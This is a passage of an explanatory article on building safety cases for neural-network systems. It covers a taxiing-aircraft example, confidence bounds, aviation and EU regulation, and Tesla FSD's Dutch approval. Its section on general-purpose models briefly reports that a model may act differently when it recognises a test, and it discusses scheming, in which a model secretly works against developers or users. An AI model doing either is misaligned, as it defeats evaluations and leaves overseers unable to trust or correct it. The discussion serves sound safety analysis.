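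A commenter in the same discussion objected that design rules for bridges work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers. The specification has to include the attacks that matter, and an AI system searching for gaps may find an attack that nobody listed.

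Omohundro and Dickson disagree less than they first appear to. When asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power and hit a bridge, Omohundro conceded that physical failures can't generally be prevented, and said engineers should aim to bound their probability and limit the damage. Dickson agrees that such estimates are useful, but doubts that they are strong enough against the threats that worry Omohundro most. For now, the evidence favours Dickson on harms that depend on human bodies and minds, and Omohundro on devices that people can design around a simple rule.

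### Where a guard is enough

A safety argument can rely mostly on the guard when the system has a safe fallback and the guard can detect in time that the fallback is needed. Tasks differ a great deal on both points.

| Task | Fallback | What the guard has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Brake | Distance from the centreline |
| Running a chemical reactor | Shut down | Known dangerous states |
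| Letting a patient control a painkiller pump | Withhold the dose | How much the patient has already had |
| Flying an airliner | Switch to a simpler flight controller | That the aircraft is nearing the limits of that controller |
| Driving a taxi in a power cut | Stop, which may block the road | Who else needs the road |
| Reading a medical scan | Ask a doctor | That the network has missed a tumour |

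The pump is another of Sha's examples. Nobody can verify the patient who presses the button, but the device can still be safe because it limits the dose.

An airliner in flight can't stop, so its guard needs a second controller that can fly the plane. That makes the guard larger and harder to verify, though the Boeing 777 shows that such a guard is possible. In the San Francisco power cut, stopping was safe for one Waymo taxi but not for hundreds at once, so people designing a guard for a fleet have to consider what happens if every vehicle stops.

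In other tasks, the guard can't detect the harm. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their distance sensors can't detect that a robot is about to put a glass too near the edge of a table. A guard that could would have to interpret images, which would make it as hard to verify as the model it was guarding. Cofer lists this as a possible problem for guards in general, asking whether engineers can make the monitors and the backup easier to verify than the network.

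Advice and computer code pose a similar problem, because the harm may appear only after someone uses them. The impossibility theorems also rule out a perfect filter for everything a program might later do.

A doctor is a good fallback for the medical scan, but the guard needs a rule for when to call one. A report of no tumour looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A detector for unfamiliar images will send some difficult scans to the doctor, but it won't catch a tumour that the network misses in an ordinary-looking scan. To find such tumours, a doctor would have to read every scan.

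## Assembling the safety case and deciding whether it is enough

Once the team has its proofs, test results, list of conditions and guard, somebody has to decide whether they justify letting the aircraft taxi. A document called a safety case supports this decision. It gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

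*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a proof or a set of test results. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and it often divides a large claim into smaller ones that people can check separately.

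A good safety case also records the reasons for doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0. In this method, the team looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. For example, a clean test record may be accurate, but a claim based on it fails if the weather in service is worse than in the tests.

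### A case for the taxiing aircraft

Suppose the team excludes wet nights, adds the guard and then runs the complete system 3 million times without a failure. The team's main claim is that, on the listed taxiways and in the listed light and weather, the aircraft goes more than 10 metres from the centreline in at most one taxi run in a million.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
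| In the test conditions, the complete system fails at most once in a million runs | 3 million runs without a failure | A worse program might have passed by luck (5%) |
| Runs in service match the test runs | The list of conditions, a rain gauge and clock to enforce it, results from airports kept out of training, and a check that the installed weights are the tested ones | The list may leave out something that matters (10%) |
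| If the network misjudges the offset, the guard stops the aircraft in time | A proof about braking, brake tests, and trials with deliberately bad networks | The guard's sensors may fail for the same reason as the network |
| Steering commands stay within the wheel's limits | A proof about the formula | The installed code may differ from the formula |

The main claim follows from the test result and the match between testing and service, because the tests covered the whole system, including the guard and the formula. The two proofs limit what can happen if the claim is false, but they don't make it more certain. A reader should always check which evidence the main claim depends on, because a team can include an impressive proof that doesn't strengthen the case.

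Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each learned component that states its assumptions and what it should deliver when they hold. The taxiing network's contract might list daylight and a clean lens as assumptions and require the estimated offset to be within E metres of the true one. When the assumptions fail, the network's software should report "unknown" instead of a number that looks as reliable as any other.

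Some of the evidence about the network can come from proofs. In *Neural network verification for safety-critical applications*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups training examples with the same label and proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each group's centre. A guard can then treat inputs outside these regions as less trustworthy. The method suits networks with a few measured inputs. For camera images, the regions would probably cover very little, as Geng and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

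Trials of the guard need a cautious reading. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, compares failure rates with a safety control on and off in otherwise identical tests. It calculates a cautious ratio by dividing the highest plausible failure rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. In its invented example, 12 of 40 runs fail without the control and 1 of 80 fails with it. The observed failure rate is 96% lower with the control, but the cautious ratio is 0.41, so the evidence supports only a 59% reduction.

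### How the doubts add up

The main claim can be false only if the test result is misleading or the conditions don't match. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most the sum of the two doubts, 5% + 10% = 15%, so confidence in the claim is at least 85%. This minimum holds however the doubts are related, which is why *R-BED* recommends the sum when nobody knows how much they overlap. If they were independent, confidence would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and if they overlapped completely, it would be 90%.

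With only two doubts, it hardly matters whether we add them or assume they are independent. But a long argument can be weak even if each step is convincing. If a safety case depends on 20 claims, each with 5% doubt, the doubts add up to 100%, so the case guarantees no minimum level of confidence. Even if the doubts were independent, confidence would be only 36%.

The 5% comes from a statistical test, so the team can treat it as a degree of belief only if it also states what it believed before the test. The 10% is a judgement that is hard to justify. By the zero-failure rule, the team would need good results at each of 29 randomly chosen new airports to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the network would do badly at fewer than 10% of similar airports.

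### Why 85% confidence can mean a 15% chance of failure

It is tempting to read "we are 85% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million" as a statement that the next run is almost certain to be safe. Bishop and colleagues showed in 2011 how little it guarantees. The statement doesn't say how bad the failure rate is if the claim is false. In the worst case the aircraft then fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next run is

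0.85 × 0.000001 + 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.15

In general, if x is the doubt and p the claimed failure rate, the bound is x + p − xp. Most of the bound here comes from the doubt, so reducing p from one in a million to one in a billion would change almost nothing: the 15% doubt would remain. To guarantee a failure chance of at most one in a million this way, the team could claim a rate half as high and be 99.99995% confident in it, but no safety case for a network comes near that level of confidence.

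The bound is so severe because it uses only the doubt and the claimed failure rate. After 3 million clean runs, it is implausible that the program would fail every time in the same conditions. If its true failure rate exceeds the limit, it probably does so only slightly, so the 5% doubt about the test result adds almost nothing to the danger. Most of the danger comes from the 10% doubt about conditions, because a clean record in one set of conditions doesn't rule out constant failure in another.

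The team can narrow the bound by limiting how bad things could get. Suppose trials in deliberately unsuitable conditions show that the guard keeps failures below one in 1,000 runs, even if the main claim is false. The worst case then becomes

0.85 × 0.000001 + 0.15 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00015

This is a thousand times better than before but still 150 times the limit, so the guard and its proof matter even though the main claim doesn't depend on them.

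Clean runs in service help too, and the first few help most. A program that always fails can't complete one clean run, so after one the worst case falls from 15% to about 4%. After 1,000 clean runs, which the fleet completes in a day, it is about one in 16,000, and after 60,000 it is about two in a million. The calculation assumes independent runs and unchanging conditions, so two clean months in summer are weak evidence of how the program will perform in the first snow. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to include doubt about independence. Even an assessor with such doubts can expect a lower failure rate after longer failure-free testing.

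On these figures, a regulator should refuse to let the aircraft make its first runs without a pilot, but might reasonably allow them with a pilot at the brakes. If the aircraft starts on the centreline at 10 metres per second and swings 5 degrees off course, it moves sideways by 0.87 metres each second. It drifts about 3 metres while stopping, so the pilot has about eight seconds to notice and brake. That is plenty of time unless the pilot has stopped paying attention after a thousand uneventful runs.

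### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Most software standards cover how a team develops a program rather than how often it fails. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) set out a theory of why the development process can count as evidence, and a plan to test that theory. Careful development makes people more confident that a program has no faults. A program without faults never fails, so an assessor who is 99% sure that the steering code has none can be at least 99% sure that it will run without failing, however many times it is used.

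This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that reads images, because such a network almost certainly gets some of them wrong. Confidence that it has no faults should be close to zero, however carefully the team trained it. A standard for learned programs therefore has to address how often they err and how much harm the errors do.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, are jointly developing such a standard for aviation, called ARP6983 and ED-324. Their 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, explains that the draft treats the trained model and its data processing as one bounded component. Engineers set requirements for the component's performance and data, and follow stricter development rules where a failure would do more harm. The draft equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a stated level of error.

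The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. It also excludes human factors and information security. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. For now, engineers have to adapt older standards, and *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* describes a way to do this for networks at levels C and D.

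The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. The proposals indicate what EASA will probably require, but nobody can yet get a network approved under them.

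In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions for officials to ask applicants, including what the system must not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, how the team chose and labelled its data, and how anyone will notice if performance declines. Similar doubts arose in the taxiing case. EASA also suggests that software tools may not need approval of their own if somebody fully and independently verifies their output, which is the reasoning behind proof checkers and guards.

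EASA divides AI systems into levels according to the role of people. The taxiing network would be at level 2 if a pilot oversaw it and at level 3 if it worked with little or no supervision. The agency's latest concept paper (EASA 2026), opened for comment until August, is the first to cover level 3. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*.

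Two published standards cover other vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but sets no required failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training data and monitoring in use. Under either standard, the maker must still decide how much doubt is acceptable.

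The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach, requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in transport and in products such as surgical robots among the high-risk uses. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In aviation, these duties will apply through EASA's rules, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to them.

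The amendment also removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate rules for machinery. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Without a log of what happened, nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Such logs cost little compared with the rest of a safety case, and they are needed to correct the case after an accident.

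### A system that regulators have approved

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver-assistance system that relies on neural networks. The system can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval followed 18 months of testing, 1.6 million kilometres of European road data and checks against more than 400 requirements.

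RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between test cars using the system in Europe and recent Tesla models without it. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. According to *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026), RDW's data experts independently repeated Tesla's statistical analysis, and RDW has reported 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident. This evidence all concerns how the car behaves on the road, and none of it requires an explanation of the network's weights.

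Evidence on this scale can reveal frequent problems, such as poor lane-keeping, but not a small difference in the death rate. Even if nobody died in the 1.6 million kilometres (about a million miles), the true death rate could be 275 times the American average that Kalra and Paddock used. The approval therefore depends heavily on the supervising driver, and it wouldn't justify removing that driver.

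The European Transport Safety Council sent RDW questions within a week of its decision (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said in June that it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. The doubt about matching conditions applies here too, since driving on Dutch roads provides little evidence about how safe the system would be in a Finnish winter.

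### How developers of general-purpose models argue for release

Nobody can write a short list of operating conditions for a general-purpose language model, because people use it for almost anything. Developers who write safety cases therefore tend to argue about particular kinds of harm. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack, and cites tests in which the model fails. Developers may also compare the model with what people can already use and argue that the model adds little risk. Lee and colleagues point out that the baseline in such comparisons is often a system that nobody certified as safe.

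An inability argument gets weaker as models improve, and it assumes that the tests revealed everything the model can do. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover some abilities only after training or release. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Once a model is capable of the harm, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards would prevent it. This again raises the problem of safeguards that share a weakness with the system they monitor.

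Barrett and colleagues examined these arguments from a customer's point of view. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They considered the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' or users' wishes. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 and an outside review of it that Barrett had led.

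They found that a company like RobotCorp needs a safety case for the model itself as one component of its own case, and that frontier developers don't currently supply one. An aircraft maker could ask its engine supplier for evidence, but RobotCorp has to make claims about a model that it can't inspect. The RobotCorp case also includes doubts about timing. Someone might detect bad code but respond too late, the model might become more capable during the period that the claim covers, or the code might be in robots already sold.

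Barrett and colleagues also worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Writing one used to require that understanding, but an AI system can now produce a document that looks coherent, and its readers are under pressure to decide quickly. They want whoever approves a release to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. That person should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The team designed tests of these abilities but hasn't yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear how well they work.

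The idea would also be useful for the taxiing aircraft. An official could ask the person responsible what would happen to the 85% if the airport repainted its lines, or how much it matters that the case treats runs as independent. Someone who can't answer such questions shouldn't sign the document, however complete it is.

### The comparison with licensed people

Aviation authorities license pilots without analysing their brains. An examiner watches a sample of the pilot's flying, a doctor checks the pilot's health, and the authority looks at the record. If this is enough for people, it seems unfair to demand an explanation of every weight in a network. A specialist quoted by Autonomy Global similarly says that pilots care whether a software feature works and warns them when it fails, not whether it is a neural network.

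The comparison shows that people can reasonably trust something without understanding its mechanism, but not that a short test is enough for a network. By the zero-failure rule, an hour's driving test without a serious mistake shows only that the learner makes fewer than about three such mistakes an hour. Examiners accept so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. Someone who notices cyclists in sunshine will notice them in drizzle, and nearly every learner wants to avoid a crash. Examiners can't assume the same of a network, which might pass the test by relying on an accidental cue such as the grass verge.

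People also tend to fail more gradually than networks do. A tired driver often drifts in the lane or brakes late before causing a crash, which gives the driver and passengers some warning. A network may be accurate on one image and 11 metres wrong on the next. People can also fail suddenly, for example from a heart attack, which is one reason airliners carry two pilots. A second copy of the same network would not provide this protection, because it would make the same mistake at the same moment.

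In other respects a network is easier to assess than a person. A team can test it millions of times, replay its mistakes and give every copy the same correction. Waymo's record on injury crashes is far stronger evidence than any driver has to provide for a licence. The comparison with people is a good argument for approving a system without analysing its weights, but only if the system already has a long record in the same conditions.

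The remaining difference is that a careless driver can lose their licence, pay damages or go to prison, and a network cannot. In June 2023, in the exchange that Chambers reproduces, Carnegie Mellon University professor Philip Koopman proposed making the manufacturer liable instead. When an AI system replaces human judgement, its maker would owe the same duty of care as the person the system replaced. The maker would be liable for negligence if the system did something that would have been negligent in that person, or failed to act where a reasonable person would have acted.

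The proposal avoids having to write a specification for good driving, because courts have spent decades deciding what a reasonable driver does. For example, if a car in working order runs a red light and hits someone, its driver will probably be found negligent. The maker of a driverless car would be liable in the same way, and couldn't excuse the crash by showing that its fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers. Koopman would also hold the maker liable if it expects a person to supervise the system in a way that no one realistically can. This matters for systems like Tesla's, whose approval depends on an attentive driver.

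Koopman calls the proposal a minimum standard, not a complete recipe for safety. It applies only after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace a safety case. It also works best for tasks that a person used to do. When 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut, the harm came largely from their number, and no single careless driver could have caused similar harm. In such a case, a court would find it harder to say what a reasonable person would have done. Still, a maker that expects to pay for negligence has good reason to take the doubts in its own safety case seriously.

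### What has to continue after release

A safety case describes one version of a program in one set of conditions, and both can change. The team should therefore decide before release what it will measure and which results will make it withdraw the aircraft from service. If it leaves that decision until airlines depend on the system, there will always be a reason to wait for more data.

Failures themselves are too rare to be a useful early warning, since at the permitted rate the fleet would have only one about every three years. The network's dangerous errors, most of which the guard catches, are much more common. If the case claims at most one in 10,000 runs, the fleet should have about three a month or fewer. The team might set these triggers:

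- Eight or more dangerous errors in a month lead to withdrawal. This would happen by chance in only about 1% of months if the claim were true, but in about 91% of months if the error rate were four times as high.
- A single failure leads to an immediate investigation, and two within 100 days lead to withdrawal. At the permitted rate, two would occur in only about 0.5% of such periods.
- Any run outside the listed conditions leads to a check of the rain gauge, the clock and the procedures.

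Withdrawal is practical only if crews stay in practice at taxiing by hand. The logs also need protection, because someone who can alter them can hide the evidence that would lead to withdrawal. They may also be ambiguous, since an override can follow a real error or a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives cautious bounds for software that makes two kinds of error, including when the assessor doesn't know which kind occurred.

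Each update needs fresh evidence, because the 5% doubt about the test result applied to the old weights. The team has no basis for 85% confidence in the new weights until it tests them. Even then, the new version has no clean runs in service, so the worst case for its first run is 15% again. If the team retrains every month, or every 30,000 runs, the worst case never falls below about three in a million. A team can reduce the danger by first releasing each version to a few aircraft, with pilots ready to brake.

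Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use a language model from another company, which may change it without notice. If it does, the application owner's safety case describes a model that is no longer in use. The contract with the supplier should let the owner keep using a fixed version while testing the next one. Evidence about one product also doesn't necessarily apply to another with the same name. RDW stresses that the American and European versions of FSD Supervised are not comparable, so a good record for one doesn't support a claim about the other.
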